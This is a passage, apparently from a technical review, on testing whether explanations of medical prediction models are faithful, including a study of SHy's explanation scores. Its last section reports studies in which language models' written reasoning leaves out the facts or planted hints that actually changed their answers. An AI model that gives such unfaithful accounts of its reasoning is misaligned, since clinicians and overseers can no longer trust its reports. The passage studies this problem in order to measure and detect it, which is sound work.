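Removal tests can give a good explanation a poor score. A test can also give a high score to an explanation that gives a clinician no information about how the model reached its prediction. SHy's own results are part of the evidence that this can happen with self-explaining models, although many builders of such models believe it can't.

### The argument for faithfulness by design

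In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) urged researchers to build models that people can understand from the start, because trying to explain black boxes afterward is likely to perpetuate bad practice. In a 2020 talk, Rudin added that interpretable models come with their own explanations, which "are faithful to what the model actually computes." Yu and colleagues use this argument to support their preference for self-explaining models over post-hoc methods. They reason that the explanation is faithful because the model uses it to make its prediction.

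The argument is strong for the models Rudin had in mind. In 2021 slides, Rudin defined an interpretable model as one that obeys field-specific constraints that make its computations easier to understand. A points score that a doctor can add up by hand meets this definition. SHy has 2.7 million parameters, and a clinician who sees its five phenotypes and their weights still can't follow how it chose the phenotypes or turned them into predictions.

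The paper *No silver bullet* points out that an explanation read directly from even a simple, interpretable model can include any number of redundant features. Suppose a decision tree tests whether a patient has diabetes, then checks every patient for hypertension, and predicts heart failure for anyone who has it. The path for a woman with both conditions lists diabetes and hypertension, although hypertension alone determines the prediction. For decision trees, a short computation can remove the redundant features.

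Neural networks that explain themselves have a more serious problem, which is that their explanations can score no better than random ones. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) tested graph neural networks (GNNs), which take graphs such as molecules as input. It compared each model's explanations with random pieces of the same graphs, equal in size. On one set of 2,039 chemical compounds, a model's explanations scored 0.22 for unfaithfulness, worse than the 0.15 for the random pieces. On another set, a different model's explanations had a perfect score of 0.00, but so did the random pieces.

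Many of the explanations beat the random pieces, but the results varied so much between datasets that Christiansen and colleagues found it hard to call these models faithful by design. They suggest that a model can be faithful to the concepts it has learned, but that this faithfulness is no longer guaranteed when it translates those concepts back into parts of the input.

### SHy's empty phenotypes

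SHy did better on all three explanation scores when Yu and colleagues trained it without the penalty on extreme phenotype weights:

| | Faithfulness | Complexity (lower is better) | Distinctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHy | 0.59 | 10.2 | 0.77 |
| SHy without the weight penalty | 0.74 | 5.1 | 1.00 |

When Yu and colleagues looked at the explanations behind these scores, they found that for most patients one phenotype had all the weight and the other four were empty.

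The Complexity and Distinctness formulas both favor explanations with empty phenotypes. An empty phenotype adds nothing to Complexity. If only one phenotype has any contents, no diagnosis can repeat across phenotypes, so Distinctness is 1 whatever that phenotype contains.

Faithfulness correlates the phenotypes' weights with the falls in the prediction when each is removed. If one phenotype has all the weight and the other four are empty, the weights are 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. Removing an empty phenotype does not change the prediction, so the falls are d, 0, 0, 0, 0, where d is the fall after removing the phenotype with contents. The correlation is exactly 1 for any positive d, whether it is 0.30 or 0.001. The average Faithfulness was 0.74, presumably because the weights did not collapse for every patient and removing the phenotype with contents sometimes raised the prediction.

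A single group of five diagnoses isn't necessarily a bad explanation. Another version of SHy that extracts only one phenotype matched the full model's Recall@20 on MIMIC-IV (42.7%) and was less than two points behind on MIMIC-III. But five badly chosen diagnoses would have received equally high explanation scores, as long as removing them lowered the prediction a little.

Yu and colleagues reported the problem and concluded that the weight penalty was important. But they used two of the three scores, Faithfulness and Complexity, to show that SHy explains its predictions better than RETAIN and other older models. The full model's scores don't come from the same collapse, because its Distinctness of 0.77 means that phenotypes overlap, and empty phenotypes can't overlap. Still, because the collapsed version also scored well, high scores are weaker evidence that SHy explains its predictions better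 than RETAIN.

### Information from outside the phenotypes

SHy's phenotypes are also not the only route by which a diagnosis can reach the prediction, because message passing mixes information between diagnoses first. One round works as follows:

new Mᵢ = σ(W((1 + ε)Mᵢ + Σⱼ Vⱼ))

Here Mᵢ is the embedding of diagnosis i, and Vⱼ is the average embedding of all the diagnoses at visit j. The sum covers the visits that include diagnosis i. W and ε are learned, and σ shrinks negative numbers.

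For example, suppose embeddings are single numbers, W is 1 and ε is 0. At her first visit, the woman with kidney disease had diabetes (1), hypertension (2) and a sprained ankle (6), which average 3. The diagnoses at her second visit average 2. She had diabetes at both visits, so the new embedding for diabetes is 1 + 3 + 2 = 6. Without the sprained ankle, the first visit would average 1.5 and the new embedding would be 4.5.

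SHy builds each phenotype from the updated embeddings of the diagnoses it keeps. A phenotype containing only diabetes would therefore pass on a value of 6 if the patient had sprained her ankle and 4.5 if she hadn't, but the clinician would see the same explanation in both cases. SHy runs two rounds of updates. The sprain changes the value for diabetes in the first round, and that change reaches kidney disease in the second, even though the doctors never recorded kidney disease at the same visit as the sprain.

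This is a reading of SHy's equations, not a result reported in the paper. The effect on predictions may be small. Yu and colleagues trained a version without message passing, and its Recall@20 was 36.5% on MIMIC-III and 41.7% on MIMIC-IV, compared with 38.3% and 42.7% for the full model. Most of SHy's accuracy therefore doesn't depend on message passing. They did not publish explanation scores for that version, whose explanations may well be more faithful than the full model's.

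SHy's fidelity objective does not prevent an uninformative explanation from scoring well either. The network that rebuilds the record uses the phenotypes' embeddings, which can contain traces of omitted diagnoses, a problem similar to concept leakage. It could therefore partly rebuild a record from phenotypes that leave out most of it.

### Explanations that encode the answer

Removing message passing would not fully solve the problem, because the choice of diagnoses can itself carry information. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues demonstrated this in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) with L2X, which trains two networks together. A selector sees the whole input and picks a few features, and a predictor predicts the answer from those features alone. On images of handwritten digits, L2X was 96% accurate when the selector could pick only one pixel.

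One pixel can't show which digit is in the image. The selector had in effect classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in the position of the pixel it picked, and the predictor had learned to decode it. Jethani and colleagues prove that a single selected feature is enough to encode the answer when the input fully determines it and there are at least as many features as possible answers.

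They also prove that such explanations can omit a feature that decides which other features matter. Their example is a model that predicts death among patients with chest pain. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, heart imaging best predicts the patient's risk. If troponin is normal, a chest x-ray may be more informative. The explanation would list the heart imaging or the x-ray but leave out the troponin result that determined which one to use.

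SHy also trains its extractors and predictor together, and the extractors see information from the whole record. SHy scores thousands of codes, so the choice of a single diagnosis could not encode its full prediction. But a record with 18 diagnoses has 262,144 possible subsets, so the choice of subset could encode a good deal about the prediction.

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, proved a similar result for self-explaining GNNs. In their example, each graph consists of red and blue points, plus one green point and one violet point. The model has to decide whether blue points outnumber red ones. A model can get every graph right as follows:

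| What the selecting part counts | What it passes on as the explanation | What the predicting part answers |
|---|---|---|
| At least as many red points as blue | The green point | No |
| More blue points than red | The violet point | Yes |

Every graph contains both a green and a violet point, so neither helps predict the answer. The model relies on the red and blue points, which never appear in its explanation. Swapping green and violet in the explanations would work equally well, so two perfect models could give opposite explanations.

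The theorem covers five existing types of self-explaining GNN. It assumes that the input determines the answer and that the part of the model that selects the explanation either keeps or drops each point. If every input contains a set of irrelevant points, one for each possible answer, a model can minimize its training objective by selecting the point that stands for its answer. For most of the five types, the objective adds a penalty on the size of the explanation to a penalty on errors. Selecting that point minimizes both, because the model makes no errors and no explanation is smaller than one point. A penalty meant to make explanations concise can thus favor useless ones.

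The theorem shows only that training permits such degenerate explanations. To see whether they occur in practice, Azzolin and colleagues trained three types of model in the ordinary way, with settings that favored short explanations. One model was 98.9% accurate on the colored points. In the run they examined closely, it highlighted the green and violet points for one answer and nothing for the other. Another model recognized handwritten digits with 87% accuracy but highlighted the background. A third judged the sentiment of short texts with 82.5% accuracy but mostly highlighted punctuation and common words such as "and."

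Other models in the same experiment gave sensible explanations: one highlighted the digit itself, and another picked out emotional words. A developer can't tell from a model's accuracy which kind of explanation it will learn.

### Whether the scores catch bad explanations

Azzolin and colleagues tested whether existing faithfulness measures would detect such explanations. They deliberately trained some models to show irrelevant explanations, then counted how many of these each measure rejected. The table gives the lowest and highest percentages across three types of model.

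| Test | Colored points | Digits | Molecules | Short texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the explanation | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
| Remove the explanation | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
| Remove random links outside the explanation | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 |
| Swap everything else for part of another graph | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
| Extension Sufficiency Test | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

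The bottom row is their own measure. It keeps the explanation, adds back random parts of the rest of the input, runs the whole model again and looks for the largest change in the output:

EST = max over x′ of d(f(x), f(x′))

Here x is the input, f is the model, d measures the difference between two outputs, and x′ is any input that contains the explanation and some, all or none of the rest of x. Trying every x′ would take too long, so Azzolin and colleagues tried 50 random ones for each x and rejected the explanation if any of them changed the prediction.

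Suppose a graph has three red points and two blue ones, and the model's explanation is the green point. Adding back only the two blue points makes blue outnumber red and changes the prediction, so the test rejects the explanation. The test missed about half of the bad explanations for colored points because 50 random draws often include no combination that changes the prediction. For one model, more draws raised the test's rejection rate to about 65%, while the other measures stayed at about 17% or below.

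The test can also separate the two hypothetical models, one that predicts heart failure if any visit includes hypertension and one that predicts it if every visit does. Both have the same shortest explanation, a single visit with hypertension. Adding other diagnoses to this explanation never changes the any-visit model's prediction, so the explanation passes. Adding a second visit without its hypertension code changes the every-visit model's prediction, so the explanation fails. Azzolin and colleagues showed in 2025 that such additions generally don't change the prediction from the shortest explanation when a positive prediction depends only on whether some pattern is present.

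The test may reject good explanations, because adding back random parts can create an input unlike the training data, and this alone may change the model's output. Azzolin and colleagues accept this because they consider it worse to pass a misleading explanation. When they ran the test on models trained to highlight everything relevant, such as all the red points or the whole digit, it wrongly rejected between 1% and 7% of the explanations. The swapping test wrongly rejected between 35% and 93%, so its 99% in the table partly reflects a tendency to reject explanations of any kind.

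The test's other limit is that an explanation padded to include the entire input always passes, because there is nothing left to add. In the ordinary training runs, one model highlighted every word of the short texts, and the test rejected none of its explanations. RETAIN would also pass if a reader counted every diagnosis with a weight as part of the explanation. The test therefore needs to be used with a measure of explanation length.

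All of these results come from colored points, digits, molecules and short texts, not patient records, and Azzolin and colleagues did not analyze SHy.

### Whether safeguards solve the problem

Builders of self-explaining models can reply that these failures are avoidable. They can add penalties that rule out degenerate explanations, consider several scores together, or test the scores on explanations known to be bad.

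Yu and colleagues' weight penalty seems to have prevented the collapse in SHy, but it acts on the weights and not on what the phenotypes contain. One weight of 0.40 and four of 0.15 would satisfy it fully. If the four phenotypes with the smaller weights were empty, emptying them again would change nothing, and the faithfulness correlation would still be 1.

For the colored points, the usual penalty on size is part of the cause. Other researchers propose training an extra network to predict the answer from whatever the explanation leaves out, and penalizing the model when that network succeeds. Azzolin and colleagues object that this encourages padding. In their ordinary training runs, one of the models that gave degenerate explanations already used a similar safeguard.

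Reading several scores together would not have exposed SHy's empty phenotypes, because all three scores improved. Counting the phenotypes that had any contents would have exposed them. In the colored-points example, testing both sufficiency and necessity would catch only some of the bad explanations. If the model receives only the green point, it counts zero red and zero blue points, picks green and gives the same answer, so the explanation seems sufficient. If the green point is missing, the predicting part has nothing to read and its output becomes undecided, so the explanation also seems necessary. The violet point fails the sufficiency test, because red and blue tie at zero and the model then looks for green.

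Azzolin and colleagues argue more generally that removing the explanation is a poor test for models of this kind. The predicting part has no other input, so its output will change even if the explanation is irrelevant. SHy's faithfulness score has the same weakness because it also measures the effect of removing parts of the explanation.

Testing a measure on explanations known to be bad works better in both examples. If Yu and colleagues had replaced the contents of the one remaining phenotype with random diagnoses, the correlation would often have stayed at 1, showing that the score could not tell good contents from bad. The same kind of control revealed which measures fail on the colored points. But a control can only reveal failures on the kinds of bad explanation someone thought to try. Jethani and colleagues proposed a check called EVAL-X, which judges the selected features with a separate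 model trained on random subsets of the input. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) later showed that explanations that merely encode the answer can pass it.

### Controls on patient records

Researchers have run simple controls of this kind on hospital data, but for post-hoc explanations. Yeo and colleagues included random rankings when they tested explanations of models that predict death in intensive care. For one network on MIMIC-III, keeping the 10% of measurements that ranked highest gave a sufficiency score of 0.056 for random rankings, better than 0.091 for attention and 0.164 for Integrated Gradients, so someone who looked only at sufficiency would have chosen the random ranking. Reading sufficiency together with average comprehensiveness did expose the random rankings as uninformative, because their average comprehensiveness was 0.001, compared with 0.100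 for attention and 0.086 for Integrated Gradients.

*A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two measures into one score, comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency), and compares six explanation methods with random ones on MIMIC-IV. The comparison covers three types of model and three tasks: predicting death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. LIME and DeepLIFT, which passes differences in the output back through the network, each did worse than random in three of the nine combinations of model and task. SHAP and Integrated Gradients always beat random. The best method overall weights attention by gradients, so it works only on models with attention. It beat random in all six combinations where it could be used.

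No published study appears to have compared a self-explaining diagnosis prediction model's explanations with a control known to be bad. Yu and colleagues compared SHy with other models and with versions of itself, but not with random phenotypes. The version with empty phenotypes came closest to such a control, but they produced it by accident.

A proper control would take little compute. For each test patient, a researcher could keep the diagnoses in SHy's phenotypes, add back random selections of the others and check whether the top-ranked predictions change. With 50 selections for each of about 750 MIMIC-III test patients, this would take about 37,500 runs of a small model. The researcher could repeat the test with equally many randomly chosen diagnoses in place of those in the phenotypes, and with a version of SHy that has no message passing. If the phenotypes did no better than random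 diagnoses, they would not be explaining the predictions. If they did much better only without message passing, the embeddings would be the likely cause of the full model's poor result.

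## Whether a correct explanation can be known in advance

Random diagnoses and other controls can show that an explanation is bad. To show that an explanation is good, researchers want to compare it with a correct one, which they call the ground truth. They use this term for two different things.

An explanation can be correct about the disease or about the model. If kidney disease and hypertension strained a woman's heart, they explain her heart failure whether or not anyone has built a model. But if a model ranked heart failure high because she had been in hospital twice, an explanation that listed kidney disease and hypertension would be right about the woman and wrong about the model. A model that counts hospital visits can still be accurate, because people who are often in hospital tend to be sicker.

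Experts who mark evidence can show only what indicates the disease, not what the model based its prediction on. *Zorro* (2021), a paper on explaining graph neural networks, compares collecting the truth about a model to asking the model what it was thinking. Researchers have therefore built artificial cases in which they know more of the correct explanation in advance.

### Planting the answer

In *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) generated data from formulas. One formula sets how strongly the features correlate, and another computes the outcome from them. In the simplest version, the outcome is a weighted sum of the features, which have weights of zero, one, two and so on, in order. They then trained models on the data and explained the predictions with several methods.

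Because they knew the formulas, they could calculate exact Shapley values for a trained model. The calculation requires knowing which values a missing feature would usually take given the others, and real datasets rarely contain enough similar cases to estimate that well. The table shows how closely some of the methods matched the exact values for a neural network when the correlation between features was 0.5.

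| Method | Correlation with exact Shapley values |
|---|---|
| SHAPR (a version of SHAP for correlated features) | 0.93 |
| SHAP | 0.81 |
| LIME | 0.71 |
| Random weights | 0.00 |
| breakDown | −0.13 |

Although breakDown came last here, it scored best on monotonicity, which checks whether the effects of features follow their ranking as researchers add them one by one. It scored 0.56 and random weights scored 0.53, so monotonicity barely separated any method from chance. Most methods also became less faithful as features became more correlated. LIME's faithfulness fell by as much as 90% when features were almost perfectly correlated. This could also be a problem with hospital records, where codes such as diabetes and insulin use occur together.

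Mincu, Baur and colleagues (2020), in *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records*, planted two patterns in artificial data that imitate measurements taken over time. The data contained 10,000 series, each with ten measurements at 100 time points. When a pattern appeared partway through a series, five of the measurements began to rise and fall in a regular wave, and the outcome linked to that pattern switched on. A recurrent neural network learned to predict the outcomes with 95% accuracy.

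Their explanation method looks for the direction in the network's internal activations that separates cases with a pattern from cases without it, then measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small step in that direction. As they had hoped, the prediction of each outcome responded to its own pattern and hardly at all to the other.

The same method was harder to interpret on MIMIC-III, where a similar network predicted acute kidney injury. The network's predictions responded only slightly to anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can harm the kidneys. Mincu and colleagues could not tell whether the network made little use of these drugs or the method had failed to find the right direction. The method also found no sign that the network had encoded the patient's sex, but they warn that this does not prove the network did not use it. They could have checked with artificial data, though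 its regular waves are much easier to detect than the course of an illness.

### Models that people can read

Another way to know the correct explanation in advance is to explain a transparent model, such as a weighted sum. Liu and colleagues did this with linear regression and found that most methods stayed faithful until the correlation between features exceeded about 0.75.

Even a transparent model can have more than one correct explanation, however. Suppose a model adds 0.25 to the risk of kidney disease for patients with diabetes and ignores everything else. A fifth of patients have diabetes, and exactly the same patients take insulin. The average risk is 0.05, so a patient with both codes is 0.20 above average. Shapley values can divide this in two ways:

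| How the calculation fills in a missing code | Diabetes | Insulin |
|---|---|---|
| As if the codes were unrelated | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Using the fact that they occur together | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The bottom row credits the insulin code, which the model never uses, because an insulin code indicates that the patient has diabetes. Liu and colleagues call the top row's approach "true to the model" and the bottom row's "true to the data." They recommend the first for explaining why a model turned down a loan, and the second for studying which genes affect the response to a drug. A clinician who wants to know whether a mistaken insulin code would affect the prediction needs the top row. The exact values in Liu and colleagues' comparison seem to follow the bottom row's approach, which would help explain why SHAPR did best.

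### Whether the model learned the planted rule

A model may not learn a rule planted in the data. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) raised this problem for graph neural networks, and *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022) describes how it arises. Several sets of clues may lead to the right outcome, and the model may have learned a different set from the one the researchers intended. A weak model may not have learned any of them. The planted answer can also be so easy to find that random guesses do well.

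Researchers can test whether a model learned the rule by breaking the rule and watching the prediction. Suppose they generate patients who develop heart failure only if they have had both kidney disease and hypertension, and the generator happens to give these patients more visits. Two models trained on the data might give these invented predictions:

| Test record | Heart failure under the planted rule | Model that learned the rule | Model that counts visits |
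|---|---|---|---|
| Both diagnoses, four visits | Yes | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Hypertension removed, four visits | No | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Both diagnoses, one visit | Yes | 0.91 | 0.11 |

On ordinary records like the one in the top row, the two models look the same. Only the altered records show that "kidney disease and hypertension" is the wrong explanation for the model that counts visits.

Researchers can also build the data so that the shortcut is less likely. Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, trained networks to recognize graphs that contain triangles. They made the graphs without triangles by generating graphs that had them and removing one link from each triangle, so the two groups differed in little else that a network could use.

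Breaking the rule, like other removal tests, can miss a diagnosis the model uses if another code carries the same information. If the prediction falls after hypertension is removed, the model depends on hypertension, but it may depend on other things too.

Agarwal and colleagues deal with multiple valid answers by scoring an explanation against each of them and keeping the best match:

accuracy = max over valid answers of (items in both) / (items in either)

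Suppose either diabetes or long-term insulin use is enough to predict kidney disease, and an explanation lists insulin and hypertension. It scores 0 against diabetes and 1/2 against insulin, so its accuracy is 0.5. This scoring avoids penalizing an explanation for naming one valid clue rather than the other. But an explanation that listed only diabetes would score 1 even if the model had relied on insulin.

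Planted answers can also test other scores. Amara and colleagues included the planted answer and its exact opposite among the explanations they scored. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) ranked explanation methods on three datasets with known answers, first by a combined score for necessity and sufficiency and then by match to the known answer. The two rankings agreed closely. This agreement is some reason to trust the combined score where no answer is known, although it might not hold for patient records.

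### Realistic patients with known illnesses

Artificial waves and triangles look nothing like patient records. *Synthetic Hospital* (Park, Chen and Dettmers, 2026), a benchmark released in September, resembles them more closely. It contains 1,268 invented patients with a total of 5,602 hospital encounters.

Park and colleagues started with practice questions for medical licensing exams, each of which describes a patient. A language model extracted the diagnoses and findings, and software matched these to standard medical codes. A program then combined questions into longer histories when the patients were similar in age and sex and shared a diagnosis. In one history, a 58-year-old man has a burst appendix, a diabetic crisis eight months later and respiratory failure eight months after that. Park and colleagues fixed nearly all of the correct answers before a language model wrote the connecting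 narrative, so those answers do not depend on what the narrative mentions.

Physicians checked the benchmark in two ways. Ten of them each judged whether ten records were real or synthetic, and they were right 53% of the time, no better than chance. Park and colleagues had taken the real records from five MIMIC-IV patients and converted them to the same format as the synthetic ones. Another physician listed 119 relationships between diagnoses that the benchmark should contain, such as the link between diabetes and chronic kidney disease. It contained 111 of them (93%). A physician had added 15 of these by hand, and the automatic method had found the other 96 (81% of the 119). Park and colleagues have not yet measured how many of the links it found are wrong.

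The known answers are about the patient's state. Models have to list a patient's diagnoses, summarize the chart, find relevant passages or work out why a doctor ordered a scan. In diagnosis prediction, the benchmark could help test whether an explanation points to parts of the chart that are relevant to a disease, but it could not show whether the model relied on them.

It is also poorly suited to forecasting. None of its tasks involves predicting the diagnoses of the next visit, and the man's respiratory failure did not develop from his appendicitis by any process that a model could learn. Both are in his history because a program grouped exam questions and a language model put them in order. To test explanations with such records, researchers would have to add a rule that links earlier illnesses to later ones, train a model on the records and check that the model follows the rule.

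### Diagnoses missing from the record

Park and colleagues built their benchmark partly because a real chart contains only what clinicians wrote down. When a model disagrees with the chart, it can be hard to tell whether the model is wrong or the chart is incomplete. This problem affects SHy's explanations because SHy adds diagnoses that doctors may have missed.

Yu and colleagues ran one test of SHy with a known answer. They randomly hid 25% or 75% of the past diagnoses of the test patients and counted how many of the hidden ones appeared in the phenotypes:

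| Share of diagnoses hidden | Recovered on MIMIC-III | Recovered on MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.83% | 10.14% |
| 75% | 0.74% | 1.67% |

Hiding a quarter of the past diagnoses removes four or five for the average MIMIC-III patient. SHy recovered about one hidden diagnosis for every five patients. That is much better than chance, since ten random guesses among 4,880 codes and one or two visits would recover only about 0.1% of the hidden diagnoses. Copying each diagnosis to the patient's other visits would be a harder baseline to beat, because chronic illnesses recur, but Yu and colleagues did not report one.

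They take the figures as evidence that SHy copes well with incomplete records. They attribute the modest recovery to the overlap penalty, which keeps phenotypes short and so leaves out missing diagnoses that the prediction does not need. This may be right, but the test cannot distinguish diagnoses that SHy restored and then dropped from those it never restored. Counting the hidden diagnoses in the enlarged record, before the extractors choose from it, would distinguish the two.

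Yu and colleagues also conclude that SHy is unlikely to add illnesses that a patient did not have. Recovery rates don't measure this. Measuring it would require knowing which illnesses were truly absent, and a missing code does not establish that. In their case study, SHy added pneumonia to the patient's first visit. This is plausible because her doctors recorded another lung disease at that visit and pneumonia later, but nobody can confirm it from the record. SHy also predicted diabetes at her next visit, which counted as an error because her doctors did not code it. Yu and colleagues defend the prediction by noting that diabetes is chronic and that she had recently developed cirrhosis, which affects how the body responds to insulin.

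Random hiding also differs from the way doctors omit diagnoses. Yu and colleagues were concerned about chronic conditions without symptoms, but their test was as likely to hide acute pneumonia as symptomless hypertension. A more realistic test would mostly hide chronic conditions that doctors recorded at one visit but not at another.

A missing code affects an explanation differently under each meaning of ground truth. Suppose SHy adds hypertension to the second visit of the woman with kidney disease and keeps it in a phenotype. If she did not have hypertension at that visit, the explanation is wrong about her, but it can still be right about the model, because SHy used the added diagnosis to compute its prediction.

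### Accurate models that differ

If every accurate model relied on the same diagnoses, researchers could work out the correct explanation once and use it for all of them. Yu and colleagues' results suggest otherwise. On MIMIC-IV, SHy was almost exactly as accurate as AdaCare and T-LSTM, a recurrent network that takes into account the time between visits. After Yu and colleagues hid 75% of the test patients' past diagnoses, the three were far apart:

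| Model | Recall@20, full records | Recall@20, 75% hidden |
|---|---|---|
| SHy | 42.7% | 32.1% |
| T-LSTM | 42.7% | 31.7% |
| AdaCare | 42.6% | 17.5% |

SHy and T-LSTM still look alike here, but they differ on nDCG@20, which gives more credit to correct diagnoses near the top of the list. SHy's score fell by 22% and T-LSTM's by 45%. Because the same missing diagnoses affected them so differently, the two models must use the records differently, although the results do not show which diagnoses each one relied on.

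Training can change a model's explanations even when its basic design stays the same. On MIMIC-III, SHy's training penalties shortened its explanations about tenfold without reducing its accuracy.

A single answer key for heart failure would therefore mark some correct explanations as wrong. If one model relies on the diabetes code and another on the insulin code, both may predict equally well, but an explanation that names insulin is correct only for the second. If several accurate models relied on the same codes, that would be some evidence about the disease, but they might all have learned the same shortcut.

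### Scoring explanations by how well they guide training

Zhang and colleagues test an explanation without knowing the correct one in advance, by using it to train a new model. They reason that causes should keep predicting the outcome when circumstances change, while shortcuts often stop working. An explanation that identifies the causes should therefore help the new model predict outcomes in data unlike its training data.

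They first explain a trained graph network with a method such as Integrated Gradients and find the most common pattern in its explanations. They then train a new network with a penalty for responding to anything outside that pattern. Finally, they test it on graphs that differ from the training data, such as heavier molecules, and compare it with a network trained without the penalty:

EGS = (guided accuracy − unguided accuracy) / unguided accuracy × 100%

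EGS stands for Explanation-Generalization Score. If the unguided network is 70% accurate on the new graphs and the guided one is 73.5% accurate, the score is 5%.

Zhang and colleagues trained 11,200 networks on two artificial datasets and two sets of real molecules. When they guided one type of network with the known answers, the scores in their main comparison ranged from 0.01% to 10.58%. On one set of molecules, most of the eight explanation methods also gave positive scores, but much lower than the known answers did. However, for each training group they reported only the best score among the groups of unfamiliar graphs they tested, which makes positive results more likely.

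A score of zero is also hard to interpret. On the triangle data, many methods scored zero because their most common pattern was a chain of three points, which occurs almost everywhere in the graphs. Every point then counted as important, so the penalty had no effect. For another type of network, even guiding it with experts' annotations sometimes reduced accuracy on real molecules.

EGS measures whether an explanation is true of the outcome, not whether it is true of the model. If a diagnosis prediction model counted hospital visits, an explanation that revealed this would be faithful, but it would probably score badly because guiding a new model toward visit counts would help little at a hospital that admits patients more readily. The method would also need changes for diagnosis prediction, because it looks for one pattern shared by many cases, while SHy extracts different phenotypes for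 each patient and uses them to score thousands of codes.

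## Whether the criteria carry over to explanations written in prose

The scores described so far apply to weights, lists of diagnoses or parts of a graph, but many newer systems produce sentences. In some, a language model predicts the diagnoses and writes its own reasons, while in others it turns another model's weights or extracted concepts into prose. Sentences have no weights, so scores that correlate weights with another measure can't be applied to them. Sentences can also contain claims that a list of diagnoses can't express, such as that diabetes has damaged a patient's kidneys.

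### Altering a fact in the case

A researcher can still delete a diagnosis and run the model again, but now has to watch both the prediction and the text. Suppose a language model predicts heart failure for the woman with diabetes and kidney disease, and writes that her failing kidneys strain her heart. Deleting the kidney diagnosis could have four results:

| Heart failure probability | New written reasons | Likely interpretation |
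|---|---|---|
| Falls | Leave out the kidneys | The text reflected something the model relied on |
| Falls | Still cite the kidneys | The prediction registered the change but the text did not |
| Stays the same | Leave out the kidneys | The text cited a diagnosis that made no difference |
| Stays the same | Still cite the kidneys | Neither the text nor the prediction registered the change |

The bottom two results don't prove that the model ignored her kidneys, because another code may carry the same information.

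In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a score. For each fact in a case, they measured how far the model's answers shifted when another language model rewrote the case without that fact, and how often the model's explanations cited the fact as a reason. The score is the correlation between these two measures, much like the one Yu and colleagues used for SHy. On 30 patient cases from medical licensing exams, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The margins of error are too wide to rank the three models.

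One case describes a 19-year-old who collapsed at cheerleading practice, was alert when she reached the hospital, and refused fluids and meals. The question asks how to manage her condition in the long term. Claude's results for three of the facts were:

| Fact | Effect on the answers | How often explanations cited it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental state on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |
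| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |

A clinician reading these explanations would think that the patient's vital signs and refusal had determined the prediction, but the explanations never mentioned the fact with the largest effect.

Cases often contain only a few facts, so a correlation computed separately for each case is unreliable. Matton and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that pools information across cases, and the same approach might work for SHy's five phenotypes. They altered one fact at a time, so their method can still give wrong results when facts are related.

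In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded, on 100 exam questions. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps and quoted the words in the question that supported each step. The researchers then blanked out the quotations one at a time, which changed the answer only about 10% of the time.

They also found that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones, and took this as a sign that the stated steps were often not the real reasons. The evidence for this is weak, because ChatGPT's correction rate is based on only about eight wrong answers and the difference for the other two models could be chance. Overall accuracy fell slightly for all three.

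Their other main experiment is more convincing because they knew what had changed the models' answers. They added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct, and the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did. In diagnosis prediction, a researcher could do the same by adding a referral letter that wrongly suggests heart failure.

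Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, ran a much larger test, with 14 models and four sets of medical questions. They edited clinical details, such as the patient's age or the severity of a condition, and checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the new detail and whether its answer changed. Neither happened in 72.9% of the edits, a figure that covers only 11 models because the researchers stored only the answers of the three commercial ones. In one example, they changed "acute" mountain sickness to "chronic," and the model went on reasoning about the acute form.

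Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so an unchanged answer was usually not a mistake. The problem was the reasoning, which mentioned the new detail in only about one edit in ten. A model might consider a patient's new age, judge it irrelevant and not mention it, so the 72.9% figure could overstate the problem.

Two other tests support the same conclusion, however. Deleting, reordering or altering steps in the reasoning changed accuracy by at most 1.6 points for 11 of the 14 models. Asking nine of the models to reason before answering lowered accuracy by a median of 0.4 points, compared with asking for the answer alone.

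Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative," meaning that it doesn't determine the answer. They distinguish it from unfaithful reasoning, which misdescribes how the model reached its answer. The distinction is fair, since a SHAP explanation can also describe a prediction accurately without determining it. But trusting decorative reasoning requires the same kind of evidence as trusting any post-hoc explanation.

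Most of the models whose reasoning they examined were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and size may matter. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, a 2026 paper on general tasks, asked language models to edit an input so that their own answer would change, then checked whether the answer changed. The success rate rose by 12 points with each doubling in model size. That is encouraging, but *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests medical models, argues that identifying what would change an answer and giving true reasons for the current one are different abilities, and that a single score should not combine them.

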